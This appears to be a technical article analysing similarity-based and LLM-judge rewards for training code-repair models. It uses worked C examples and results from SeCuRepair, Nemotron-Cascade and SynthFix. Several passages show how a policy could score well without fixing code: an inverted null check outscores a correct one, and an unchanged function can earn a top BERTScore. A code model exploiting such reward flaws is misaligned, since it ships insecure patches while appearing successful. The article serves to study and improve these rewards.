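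$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{tree}} = \frac{|S(\hat{y}) \cap S(y)|}{|S(y)|} \qquad \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{data}} = \frac{|E(\hat{y}) \cap E(y)|}{|E(y)|}$$

$S$ is the set of subtrees in a piece of code, and $E$ is the set of its data-flow edges. Both formulas divide by the size of the reference's set, so extra code in the candidate does not lower either score. Compared with CodeBLEU, the reward drops the keyword term and adds a comparison of control flow.

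### Comparing control-flow graphs

A control-flow graph has a node for each statement and an edge wherever the program can go directly from one statement to another. A condition normally has two outgoing edges, one for each branch. Yang and colleagues build these graphs with Joern, an open-source tool for analysing code.

The obvious way to compare two such graphs is graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other, where each change adds, deletes or relabels a node or an edge. To find it, an algorithm has to work out which node in one graph corresponds to which node in the other. With 20 statements in each graph, there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them all. Good algorithms skip most of these pairings, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graphs.

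In reinforcement learning, the policy can't be updated until the rewards are computed, so a few difficult graph comparisons could delay the whole update. SeCuRepair's training batches contain 1,024 vulnerable functions with eight patches each, so one batch needs up to 8,192 comparisons. A time limit might have been workable because most functions are small, but the same patch could then get a different reward on a slower machine.

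Yang and colleagues instead chose a Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel, which Nino Shervashidze and colleagues described in 2011. A graph kernel is a function that measures how similar two graphs are, and this one counts the local patterns they share. To find these patterns, it repeatedly replaces each node's label with a new one that also records the labels of the node's neighbours.

A small function is enough to show one round. It writes a value through a pointer, and the reference patch has added the null check:

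```c
int store(int *p, int v) {
    if (p == NULL) return -1;
    *p = v;
    return 0;
}
```

Each statement starts with a label: C for a condition, W for a write and R for a return. Its new label is the old one followed, in brackets, by the sorted labels of the statements that can run next. The table compares the reference with a wrong patch that puts the same check after the write, so the program crashes before reaching the check.

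| Statement | Starting label | New label, reference | New label, check after the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| null check | C | C(R, W) | C(R, R) |
| `*p = v` | W | W(R) | W(C) |
| `return -1` | R | R() | R() |
| `return 0` | R | R() | R() |

The kernel then counts how often each label occurs, including the starting labels. For the reference, the counts are 1 for C, 1 for W, 2 for R, 1 for C(R, W), 1 for W(R) and 2 for R(). These six numbers form a vector $\phi(y)$, and the kernel value $k$ of two graphs is the dot product of their vectors. Dividing by the kernel values of each graph with itself puts the result between 0 and 1:

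$$\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{control}}(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{k(\hat{y}, y)}{\sqrt{k(\hat{y}, \hat{y})\; k(y, y)}}$$

The reference's kernel value with itself is 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 12, and the patch with the late check also has a value of 12 with itself. The two graphs share all their starting labels, which contribute 6, but only R() among the new labels, which contributes 4. Their similarity is therefore 10/12 = 0.83. Counting only the starting labels would give a similarity of 1, so the late check lowers the score only because of the relabelling.

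The unrepaired function has only a write followed by a return. Its kernel value is 4 with itself and 6 with the reference, so its similarity is 6/√(4 × 12) = 0.87. It therefore scores slightly higher than the patch that adds the check in the wrong place. The two should score the same because both leave the program vulnerable, and 0.87 is high for a function without the null check.

A developer could also write the correct function as `if (p != NULL) { *p = v; return 0; } return -1;`. The text and syntax tree change, but the control-flow graph still has a condition that leads either to a return or to a write followed by a return, so the control-flow similarity is 1.

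Each round needs only one pass over the edges, plus some sorting, so it runs quickly even on long functions. More rounds carry information further through the graph. A second round lowers the late check's score to 14/18 = 0.78, while the unrepaired function stays at 0.87. Yang and colleagues call the kernel an approximation of the structural comparison, but it does not estimate the number of edits. It can give a score of 1 to two different graphs, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two separate rings of three, because every node has the same surroundings. Ordinary functions rarely have graphs like that.

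### An equivalent check and an inverted check

The null check in `store` is a good test of the whole reward. The reference patch inserts `if (p == NULL) return -1;`. Candidate A inserts `if (!p) return -1;`, which is equivalent in C. Candidate B inserts `if (p != NULL) return -1;`, which reverses the check, so the function rejects every valid pointer and crashes on a null one.

BLEU compares the tokens of the inserted line. If `-1` counts as one token, the reference and B each have nine tokens and A has eight.

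| | Single tokens | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `!p` | 7/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| B: `p != NULL` | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 |

B scores much higher because it replaces one token and leaves the rest in place. B also scores higher on CodeBLEU's keyword term, 0.94 to 0.83. Both candidates contain `if` and `return`, but A's individual tokens match slightly less well, and it loses 12% for being shorter.

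For the tree match, it matters how the scorer writes down a subtree. Microsoft's public code for CodeBLEU uses a parser library called tree-sitter. It visits every node that has children, turns the subtree below it into a string with the library's `sexp()` function, and checks whether each string from the reference also occurs among the candidate's strings. Such a string lists the kinds of nodes in the subtree and leaves out the original text. Tree-sitter also normally prints only named nodes, and in its grammar for C an operator such as `==` is unnamed. The condition in the reference comes out roughly like this:

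```
(parenthesized_expression (binary_expression (identifier) (null)))
```

The condition in B produces the same string, because the string leaves out `!=` just as it left out `==`. B therefore matches the reference's tree perfectly.

The condition in A has a different shape, since `!` takes one operand and `==` takes two. If we treat `NULL` and `-1` as leaves and ignore the root node that the parser adds, the reference has four subtrees: the `if` statement, the bracketed condition, the comparison and the return statement. Only the return statement also occurs in A, so A's tree match is 1/4. A subtree includes everything below its top node, so the difference in the comparison also stops the condition and the `if` statement from matching. Scoring smaller pieces of the tree separately would limit this effect. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) instead represents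 each program's tree as a sparse vector of features.

The inserted line contains no data-flow edge because it reads `p` once and assigns nothing. The formula for data-flow similarity would give 0/0 on that line alone. The whole function does have edges, since the condition and the write both use the `p` that the caller passed in, and the write also uses `v`. These edges don't depend on how the condition tests `p`, so A and B both score 1.

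The three versions also have the same control-flow graph, in which a condition leads either to a return or to the write. Labeling the edges true and false would not distinguish them, because all three versions return −1 when their conditions are true. B's condition is true for the wrong pointers, and a graph of statements does not contain that information.

| Term | A: equivalent | B: inverted |
|---|---|---|
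| BLEU, inserted line | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Tree similarity, inserted line | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Data-flow similarity, whole function | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control-flow similarity, whole function | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The reward is 0.24 higher for B, the patch that breaks the function, than for A. If A and B form a GRPO group, A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1, so the update makes B more likely. The structural terms widen the gap from 0.22 under BLEU alone and raise B's score from 0.60 to 0.90. CodeBLEU also favors B, scoring it 0.88 and A 0.61 with equal weights. The gap grows to 0.33 with the weights that Ren and colleagues recommended.

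SeCuRepair's own code may produce different numbers. Yang and colleagues use tree-sitter to check that a patch parses, but their formula doesn't define what a subtree's label contains. If the label includes operators, B's comparison, condition and `if` statement no longer match, and B's tree similarity falls to 0.25, the same as A's. B's reward is then 0.71, still higher than A's 0.66.

The data-flow and control-flow terms also leave some choices to the implementer. Microsoft's code extracts data flow for Python, Java, Ruby, Go, PHP, JavaScript and C#, but not for C, so a reward for C functions needs another extractor. Its implementer must decide whether to rename variables as CodeBLEU does and how to score against references that have no data-flow edges. The reward's description also does not specify the graph kernel's starting labels or number of rounds. If the labels contained the full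 text of each statement, the conditions in A and B would both fail to match, and both candidates would drop to 0.75. If the tool split a condition into separate operations, `!p` would probably lose more than `p != NULL`, because `!p` has fewer parts.

None of these choices puts A ahead, because B scores higher than A on BLEU and at least as high on the other three terms. To reverse the order, a designer could rewrite both patches into a standard form before comparing them, for example by turning every `!p` on a pointer into `p == NULL`. Candidate A would then score 1 on all four terms. Such rules take little compute and are safe for common idioms, but somebody has to write one for each idiom, and the scorer has to be able to identify `p` as a pointer.

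The pair is realistic. Yang and colleagues show a repair of CVE-2021-29513, a null-pointer fault in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, where the developer wrote `descr->fields == nullptr` and the trained model wrote `!descr->fields`. They present this as a sign that the model learned the purpose of the fix. The example shows that training on this reward didn't stop the model from writing a different form, but it is poor evidence that the reward recognises equivalence, because the reward gives the model's version less credit than the developer's.

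### What the structural terms capture and miss

The three structural terms fix some of the faults of token overlap. Layout no longer affects the score, at least in C. Variable names don't affect the tree term, nor do they affect data-flow similarity if the scorer numbers the variables as CodeBLEU does. Control-flow similarity can detect a check in the wrong place, and it can give full credit to a fix that arranges the same steps differently. Data-flow similarity can detect a wrong variable, as it did when the Java function returned the total instead of the mean.

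How well this works depends on details that the formulas don't show. The near-miss patch for `copy_name`, the text-copying function from the start, checks `src` when it should check `buf`. Its tree and control-flow graph are the same as the reference's, so only the data-flow comparison can catch the error. By hand count, the reference has nine data-flow edges, four of which lead from `buf` to a later use of `buf`. The near miss lacks one of those four, so a scorer that counts every edge gives it 8/9 = 0.89. A scorer that keeps a set of variable pairs gives it 1, because the pair (`buf`, `buf`) still occurs elsewhere in the function. Yang and colleagues define their term with sets and describe the nodes as variables, so their reward may well miss this error.

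Even when the scorer counts every edge, the near miss scores higher than the equivalent fix, which wraps the two writes in `if (buf != NULL) { … }`. The equivalent fix scores 1 for data flow and 0.84 for BLEU. It has one fewer return statement than the reference, which lowers its control-flow similarity to 0.95 after one round. Its mean would be 0.946 even if its tree matched perfectly, which it does not. The near miss scores 0.951 for BLEU, 1 for the tree, 0.89 for data flow and 1 for control flow, for a mean of 0.960. Only the data-flow term ranks the two correctly, and it is too small a part of the average to change the result.

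More generally, these comparisons can miss a changed operator. Yang and colleagues argue for CodeBLEU over exact match with the example of rewriting `if (a > b)` as `if (b < a)`, which means the same. A tree match that ignores operators gives this rewrite a full score because both conditions compare two identifiers. For the same reason, it gives a full score to `if (a < b)`, which means the opposite. Data flow and control flow do not distinguish the two rewrites either, because the same variables go into the condition and the same statements follow it.

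Microsoft's method drops the values of constants in a similar way, so `return -1` and `return 0` have the same tree, as do `malloc(n + 1)` and `malloc(n + 2)`. In security code, a difference of one can determine whether a program writes past the end of a buffer. A tree match would detect that a patch left out the `+ 1` altogether, because the addition would be missing from the tree, but it does not detect a wrong number in the right place.

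None of the three representations captures what a called function does. Suppose a C program calls `memcpy` to copy data between overlapping regions of memory. `memcpy` does not allow overlap, so the developer's fix replaces it with `memmove`, which does. Both calls take the same three arguments in the same order. If the scorer compares whole functions and ignores the names of called functions, the unrepaired code has the same tree, data flow and control flow as the fixed code. Including function names in the labels would distinguish the two calls, but the labels would still not represent what either function does. A patch that calls a project's own wrapper for `memmove` would be penalized as much as one that calls `memcpy`.

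For faults like these, a change of one token decides whether the patch works, and if the scorer ignores operators and names, that change affects only the BLEU term. With the near miss's BLEU of 0.951 and a score of 1 on each of the other three terms, the reward is 0.988. An unedited function could earn that much when the developer's whole fix was to change `<=` to `<`.

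## Scoring a patch with a learned model

A formula over tokens, trees or graphs treats `!buf` and `buf == NULL` as the same check only if somebody has written a rule for it. A neural network trained on a lot of code may have learned the equivalence without such a rule. Some reward designers use a network to compute vectors for the tokens in the patch and the reference, then compare the vectors. Others show both patches to a language model and ask for a verdict.

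### Matching token vectors

Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced BERTScore in 2019 to evaluate generated text. It uses a network such as BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once and turns each token into a vector. The vector depends on the token and the text around it, so `buf` in a null check and `buf` in a return statement get somewhat different vectors. BERTScore measures the similarity of two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

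Each token in the reference $y$ is then paired with its most similar token in the candidate $\hat{y}$, and the average similarity is the recall. Precision does the same from the candidate's side, and the usual score, $F_1$, combines the two:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(\mathbf{y}_i, \hat{\mathbf{y}}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(\mathbf{y}_i, \hat{\mathbf{y}}_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

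This soft matching should help with renamed variables, because two names that play the same role can have similar vectors. It is less suited to catching a near miss. The reference for `copy_name` checks `buf`, and the near miss checks `src`. The `buf` in the reference's check doesn't have to pair with that `src`, because the maximum runs over the whole candidate, which uses `buf` in four other places.

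As a made-up example, suppose a reference token scores 1 against the same token in the same place, 0.9 against the same token elsewhere, and 0.5 against its closest match when the candidate doesn't contain that token. The near miss has a recall of 52.9/53 = 0.998, the equivalent fix 52.2/53 = 0.985, and the unrepaired function 50.5/53 = 0.953. A real network would give other numbers, but the near miss has a built-in advantage because it contains nearly every token of the reference. An inverted check may score even higher than in this example, because networks learn vectors from the contexts in which tokens appear, and `==` and `!=` appear in much the same contexts.

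### PairCode and SecRepair

Islam, Karkevandi and Najafirad (2024), in *Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained a repair model for C and C++ on a reward that adds BERTScore to CodeBLEU:

$$R = R_{\text{CodeBLEU}} + R_{\text{BERT}}$$

Masud and colleagues call this system PairCode. They intend CodeBLEU to reward the added security code and BERTScore to check that the function still does its job.

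The description of the second term is inconsistent. In the text, BERTScore compares the generated function with the vulnerable input, but in the formula the comparison is with the reference patch. If the comparison is with the input, a policy can get the highest possible BERTScore by returning the function unchanged. Islam and colleagues also call the score the F1 measure, but the formula averages over only the reference's tokens, which makes it recall. Extra code in the candidate therefore barely lowers the score.

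Islam and colleagues compared this training with supervised fine-tuning on three sizes of CodeGen2, an open code model. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, BLEU rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest common subsequence, rose from 0.81 to 0.88. The smallest model's BLEU rose more, from 0.50 to 0.70. But BLEU is one of the four terms in CodeBLEU, so the evaluation largely measured what the training had rewarded. They acknowledge that neither metric captures whether a repair makes the code secure.

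The paper's case studies don't fill the gap. In one, a function copies an IPv6 address with `memcpy`. The fine-tuned model returned the function unchanged, while the model trained by reinforcement learning added the condition `dest != src && src != NULL`. The paper presents this as a repair of a buffer overflow. The condition guards against a null source pointer, but it doesn't check any sizes, so it could not prevent an overflow.

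SecRepair, a related system from an overlapping team, is harder to assess because accounts of its reward conflict. Masud and colleagues list it with PairCode as a system that scores patches by CodeBLEU and BERTScore. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes a reward that combines unit tests, semantic similarity and a bonus for removing unsafe patterns. The system's own paper, *LLM-Powered Code Vulnerability Repair with Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Reward* (Islam, Khoury and colleagues, 2024), states in its abstract that reinforcement learning with a semantic reward trains the system to write code comments that explain the vulnerability to a developer. The abstract is the most direct source of the three, and if it is right, SecRepair is poor evidence about rewards for patches.

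### Nemotron-Cascade: a yes/no question

A language model can judge a patch as a whole instead of matching it token by token. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used one as the judge when training NVIDIA's general-purpose reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on one domain at a time, including mathematics and competitive programming, and finished with fixing GitHub issues. For that last stage they wanted to avoid running code, because the effort of managing Docker environments had limited earlier projects to around 10,000 training problems.

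The judge is Kimi-Dev-72B, an open-weight coding model from Moonshot AI. Its prompt contains the issue, the relevant source files, the reference patch and the policy's patch. The model judges whether the policy's patch resolves the issue and may answer only "YES" or "NO". The reward is the probability it assigns to "YES". Patches that match the reference exactly, leave the code unchanged or cannot be parsed get fixed rewards instead.

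Using the probability turns a yes/no question into a graded score. If the judge gives "YES" a probability of 0.95 for one patch and 0.60 for another, it would probably answer yes both times, but the first patch earns more. This avoids most ties, which would leave GRPO nothing to learn from. It also saves computation because the judge doesn't write out an analysis before its verdict. That saving matters over the 14B model's training run, which had 120 steps with 128 problems per step and 16 patches per problem, or about 246,000 patches. But without a written analysis, the judge can't trace a subtle error step by step.

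The judge is instructed to use its own knowledge to decide whether a patch resolves the issue, with the reference as evidence about the right answer. The patch need not be the same as the reference, so Wang and colleagues' name for this score, semantic similarity, isn't quite accurate. The judge could therefore accept a patch that adds harmless behaviour, such as a log message, to the developer's fix. In principle, it could also reject a copy of an incomplete reference, but exact copies get a reward of 1 without reaching the judge.

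### How much the judge added

The most useful evidence is an ablation in which Wang and colleagues trained the same model on different rewards. They started from an intermediate 14B model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. One reward used the judge's probability, and the other replaced it with a lexical score like SWE-RL's but kept the fixed rewards. They also tried each reward with scores below 0.5 set to zero.

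The models attempted SWE-bench issues in two settings. In the easier one, the prompt contained the files the developer had changed. In the other, it contained four files picked by a search step, which may have included irrelevant files or missed the right one. Each model made four attempts per issue. The table gives the average share of issues solved per attempt and the share solved at least once in four attempts.

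| Reward | Right files, average | Right files, once in four | Retrieved files, average | Retrieved files, once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Lexical, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Judge, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

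Without the cut-off, the judge beats the lexical score in all four columns, but its average leads are small, at 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points, or about two and five issues if the test set is the usual 500. Training on the lexical score achieved roughly 70% of the judge's improvement in both settings (0.9 of 1.3 points, and 2.4 of 3.5). With the cut-off on both rewards, the averages differ by only 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the lexical reward leads by a point in the second column.

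Differences of this size could easily be noise. In a companion experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the judge and varied the maximum prompt length during training. With the right files, the average was 44.0%, 43.0%, 44.1% and 42.8% as the limit rose from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. There is no obvious reason for this down-up-down pattern, so swings of about a point probably have little to do with the training method. The ablation is therefore weak evidence that a judge beats text similarity, but better evidence that both rewards help.

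The cut-off raised the lexical results in all four columns, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, but lowered three of the judge's four results. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical scores under 0.5 are unreliable guides, while the judge's low scores still carry information. This is plausible, because a low lexical score may just reflect different wording, which would make 0.3 no better a sign than 0.2. A 0.3 from the judge is at least based on a reading of both patches. However, the differences are again small enough that chance could explain them.

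For vulnerability repair, Masud and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned model's judgement when overlap with the reference is too weak for similarity to be useful.

In the main training runs, which used the judge without a cut-off, the repair stage brought clear gains on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Before the stage | After the stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning only | 33.3% | 38.5% | 5.2 points |
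| 8B, reasoning and instant answers | 31.6% | 37.2% | 5.6 points |
| 14B, reasoning only | 39.6% | 43.1% | 3.5 points |

The judge can't be credited with all of this, because the stage also trained the models on longer prompts that mixed the right files with irrelevant ones. Their earlier fine-tuning had shown them only the right files. This difference probably explains why the ablation's gains were larger with retrieved files, whichever reward the training used. The 14B model scored 43.1%, slightly above the 42.2% of Together AI's DeepSWE, a 32B model trained on test results. Training without execution can therefore produce a competitive model, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show which reward is better.

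### Vul-R2: a critic for vulnerability repair

Vul-R2 uses a judge to score patches for vulnerabilities in C and C++. According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair*, supervised fine-tuning first teaches a Qwen model to reason about a flaw before writing the patch. Reinforcement learning follows, with a curriculum (a planned order of training problems). The reward has three parts: a second language model's verdict on whether the patch fixes the vulnerability, the patch's similarity to the reference, and a score for the answer's format. Masud and colleagues instead say that the second model, called the critic, replaces reference matching, but the survey's more detailed account includes both.

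The critic labels each patch fixed or not fixed, so it often cannot rank the patches in a group. Suppose the policy samples the equivalent fix and the near miss for `copy_name`, and the critic accepts both. The update would then favour the near miss, because only similarity separates the two patches and the near miss scores higher on it. Similarity also determines the ranking when the critic rejects every patch in a group. The critic improves the ranking only in groups where it accepts some patches and rejects others, and only if it is right.

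Both surveys describe the critic's output as a reward for "verifiable" answers or as the work of a verifier. These terms usually refer to a check with a definite result, such as a test or a comparison with a known numerical answer. A critic's assessment of a patch is not guaranteed to be definite in this way.

### Can a model recognise a security fix?

SeCuRepair objects to language-model judges, arguing that they often cannot tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. The usual evidence is PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that Yangruibo Ding and colleagues released in 2024. It includes pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. In the strictest test, a model gets credit for a pair only if it labels the first function vulnerable and the second safe. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well on this test as random guessing.

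A near miss and a correct fix are often nearly identical, like the two functions in such a pair, so a judge that cannot tell those functions apart might approve almost any patch in the right place when used as a reward. But the result is from 2024 and the models tested are now several generations old, so a current judge may have a different error rate.

PrimeVul's task is also harder than a reward model's. In PrimeVul, the model gets a single function and must decide whether anything in it is unsafe, without being told where to look. Nemotron-Cascade's judge gets a description of the problem and a developer's fix as a reference. For `copy_name`, the reference shows that the danger is a null `buf`, so the judge only has to detect that the near miss checks `src` instead. This takes much less security knowledge than finding the fault unaided.

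This is a good reply, but a judge given the reference can still score a patch by how much it looks like the reference. It would then approve the near miss and mark down the equivalent fix, as text similarity does. Some comparisons also depend on code missing from the prompt. If the policy's patch calls a project's own wrapper for `memmove`, the judge can't check what the wrapper does unless the prompt includes its definition.

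The Nemotron-Cascade ablation tests the judge only indirectly, through the policies trained on its scores. It also concerns ordinary GitHub issues, whose text often describes the wrong behaviour in detail. A vulnerability may leave normal behaviour unchanged and matter only for an input that an attacker has designed, so a judge that works on issues may not work on vulnerabilities. For SeCuRepair, Yang and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how close a patch was in meaning to the reference. Such ratings are useful for evaluation but far too slow to collect for a training reward.

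A more recent measurement, from mathematics, suggests that judges can be too generous. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2 on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. The model's grades averaged 73.8% over 64 gradings per proof, while human experts gave 61.9%. Averaging did not remove the excess because it cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. A stricter rule for combining the grades lowered the score to 57.7%, about four points below the experts. The size of the error may not transfer from proofs to patches, but the same method can reveal a bias in patch grading, by comparing the judge's grades with trusted verdicts on the same answers.

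The strength of the judge matters too. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human preferences between general answers, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model was unstable, and the best version before collapse came after 350 steps. Three measures to limit noisy rewards extended this to 950 steps. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures. The policies differed between the two experiments, so size may not be the whole explanation, but the result is still a reason to be careful about replacing a large judge with a small one to save money.

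### What Nemotron-Cascade 2 kept

NVIDIA used a judge again in March 2026 for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It did so because most of the repair problems still had no environment for running the code. Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier judge, Kimi-Dev-72B, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

They also excluded a problem from the update if none of its 16 patches scored above 0.5. They found that such hard problems made training less stable and less effective, probably because GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards. If the judge gives four patches scores of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.00, these scores indicate that all four are almost certainly wrong, but GRPO still gives the first an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41.

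The earlier cut-off has nearly the same effect on such a group, because four scores of zero produce no advantage. The two rules differ when at least one patch scores well. With scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the cut-off treats the last three as equally bad, while the new rule keeps the judge's ranking. This fits the earlier finding that the judge's low scores are worth keeping, at least when the group contains a high-scoring patch.

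The gains on SWE-bench Verified were smaller than in the first version. The average rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a fixed procedure that retrieves five files and prompts the model for a patch. The team also tested the model in OpenHands, a framework in which a model works as an agent, searching the repository, editing files and running tests over many turns. The average in that setting rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. A one-point gain is too small to prove much, but it is consistent with the team's view that better patch-writing carries over to agents.

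Yang and colleagues then added training based on execution. The judge had scored only patches that the policy wrote in a single answer, but an agent must also learn which files to open, which commands to run and what to do when a test fails. In the added training, the agent works inside a runnable repository for up to 200 turns, and compilation and unit tests determine the reward.

The finished model solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, slightly less than the 50.8% reported after the judge's stage. The two figures may come from different checkpoints or settings, so it isn't clear whether training on tests raised or lowered the score.

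## Combining the scores and training on them

Most reward designs first check whether a patch meets a few simple conditions, called gates. A patch that fails a gate gets a fixed reward, however much it resembles the reference. Three of the systems described so far set their gates quite differently.

| | SeCuRepair | Nemotron-Cascade | RewardRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch does not parse or compile | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
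| Patch leaves the code unchanged | no special rule | 0 | −0.4 |
| Other patches | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The order of the first two rows matters when a weak policy rarely writes anything better. Suppose a GRPO group contains three patches that don't parse and one unchanged copy. With Nemotron-Cascade's values, the copy gets an advantage of +1.73, so the update makes copying more likely. RewardRepair's values, if used with GRPO, would give the copy −1.73 and make the patches that don't parse more likely.

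Neither order suits every model. Nemotron-Cascade's policies solved at least 30% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, so they probably rarely produced such a group. Ye and colleagues worked with models that often returned the faulty code. If a designer gives both outcomes the same reward, a group containing only those outcomes produces no advantages and does no harm.

A penalty for unchanged code should not end up rewarding larger edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues train with an edit-aware reward to reduce over-editing, in which a model overwrites correct code along with the bug.

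Gates also affect how much the other scores matter. If three valid patches score 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 and a fourth gets 0 because it doesn't parse, the advantages are +0.65, +0.58, +0.50 and −1.73. The update mainly trains the policy to write code that parses, and the ranking of the valid patches has little effect. Once nearly every patch passes the gates, the advantages depend mostly on the small differences between valid patches.

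### Weights and influence

SeCuRepair's plain mean looks neutral, but equal weights don't give the terms equal influence under GRPO. If patch $i$ scores $s_{ik}$ on term $k$, and the term has weight $w_k$, the patch's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(s_{ik} - \bar{s}_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the term's average in the group and $\mathrm{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation of the combined rewards. A term therefore counts only to the extent that it varies within the group. For the equivalent and inverted null checks in `store`, data flow and control flow made up half the weight and had no influence at all, because both patches scored 1 on both terms.

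The next table shows a made-up group in which two terms disagree. The last column gives the sum of the terms after normalising each one within the group.

| Patch | BLEU | Data flow | Mean | Advantage | Terms normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.87 | +1.32 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.17 | +0.82 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.49 | −0.60 |

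Patch 1 has the worst data-flow score but the highest advantage, because BLEU varies by 0.40 and data flow by only 0.06. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis, which found that the terms with the highest variance can dominate GRPO's advantages. Normalising the terms first gives patch 3 the highest advantage. But it also gives a 0.02 difference in data flow a large effect on the advantages, which helps only if that difference is meaningful.

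Weights can also come from data, as Ren and colleagues' recommended weights for CodeBLEU did. A designer with a few hundred patches and their test results could fit the weights to predict which patches pass.

Some evidence suggests that adding structural terms helps. When Yang and colleagues replaced a reward based only on BLEU with SeCuRepair's four terms, CodeBLEU on the test set rose by a relative 7.67%. However, CodeBLEU itself contains terms similar to three of those four. The four-term run also continued from the BLEU run's checkpoint, and Yang and colleagues report no control that continued with BLEU for the same time, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

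### SynthFix: a reward with many terms

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SYNTHFIX*, built a much broader reward for repair in C, JavaScript and Python. It is a weighted sum of terms, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Syntax tree | Whether the patch parses, with a steep penalty if not |
| Control flow and data flow | Overlap of nodes, edges and paths with the reference's graphs |
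| Linter | Whether the code passes static checks without warnings |
| Security scanner | Absence of vulnerable patterns found by Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool |
| Execution | Share of public tests passed, where tests exist |
| Repair effect | Whether the edit adds guards, bounds checks, error handling and the like |

When tests exist, the reward gives the most weight to public tests and repair effect. Without tests, it relies on parsing, structure, the scanner and similarity to the reference. The paper describes these weights only in words, so it's hard to tell how much each term contributes. The repair-effect term needs no reference patch, but it can credit an incorrect patch that resembles a correct one. In `copy_name`, for example, a patch that checks `src` can earn credit for adding a guard, even though it checks the wrong pointer.

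In SynthFix, a small neural network called the router assigns each training batch either to supervised fine-tuning or to reinforcement learning with this reward. The choice depends on the complexity of the syntax trees, the depth of the control-flow graphs and the length of the code. Zhang and colleagues expected supervised fine-tuning to suit simple fixes and the reward to help with complex ones. The table gives their exact-match results for CodeLLaMA-7B, an open code model from Meta.

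| Training | FixJS (JavaScript) | CodeFlaws (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.8% | 18.7% |
| Reward only | 23.4% | 31.2% |
| Both, fixed schedule | 40.7% | 33.1% |
| Both, with the router | 42.0% | 35.6% |

Training on the reward alone lowered exact match on FixJS but raised it on CodeFlaws, and the other three models in this comparison showed the same pattern. Mixing the two methods gave most of the improvement over supervised training, and the router added one to three points.

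Zhang and colleagues also removed the tree, control-flow and scanner terms one at a time. Removing the scanner term hurt most, lowering CodeLLaMA-7B's exact match by 9.0 points on FixJS and 8.6 on CodeFlaws. They conclude that security feedback drives the results. This is odd for CodeFlaws, a set of faulty programs from programming competitions, because a security scanner should give little feedback on most of their bugs.

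An appendix compares SynthFix with supervised fine-tuning on five models and three benchmarks, using a shorter training schedule (four epochs instead of ten), and reports much weaker effects. CodeBLEU rose with SynthFix in eight of the 15 comparisons and fell in seven, with a median change of +0.07 points. For CodeLLaMA-7B on CodeFlaws, the main text reports a gain of 5.1 points and the appendix a loss of 0.2. The shorter schedule may explain some of the difference.

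The appendix also has results from running tests, which are more informative. They cover 375 CodeFlaws bugs and a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Greedy decoding means the model picks the most probable token at each position.

| Model and choice of patch | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, greedy | 44 (11.7%) |
| SynthFix, greedy | 49 (13.1%) |
| SynthFix, random choice from 16 patches | 39 (10.4%) |
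| SynthFix, best of 16 by automatic checks | 64 (17.1%) |
| SynthFix, perfect choice from 16 patches | 82 (21.9%) |

SynthFix's training fixed five more bugs than supervised fine-tuning. Sampling 16 patches and choosing among them fixed another 15, using checks that include public tests where these exist. For this model, the reward's components seem more useful for choosing patches than for training, although five bugs are too few to measure the effect of training well.

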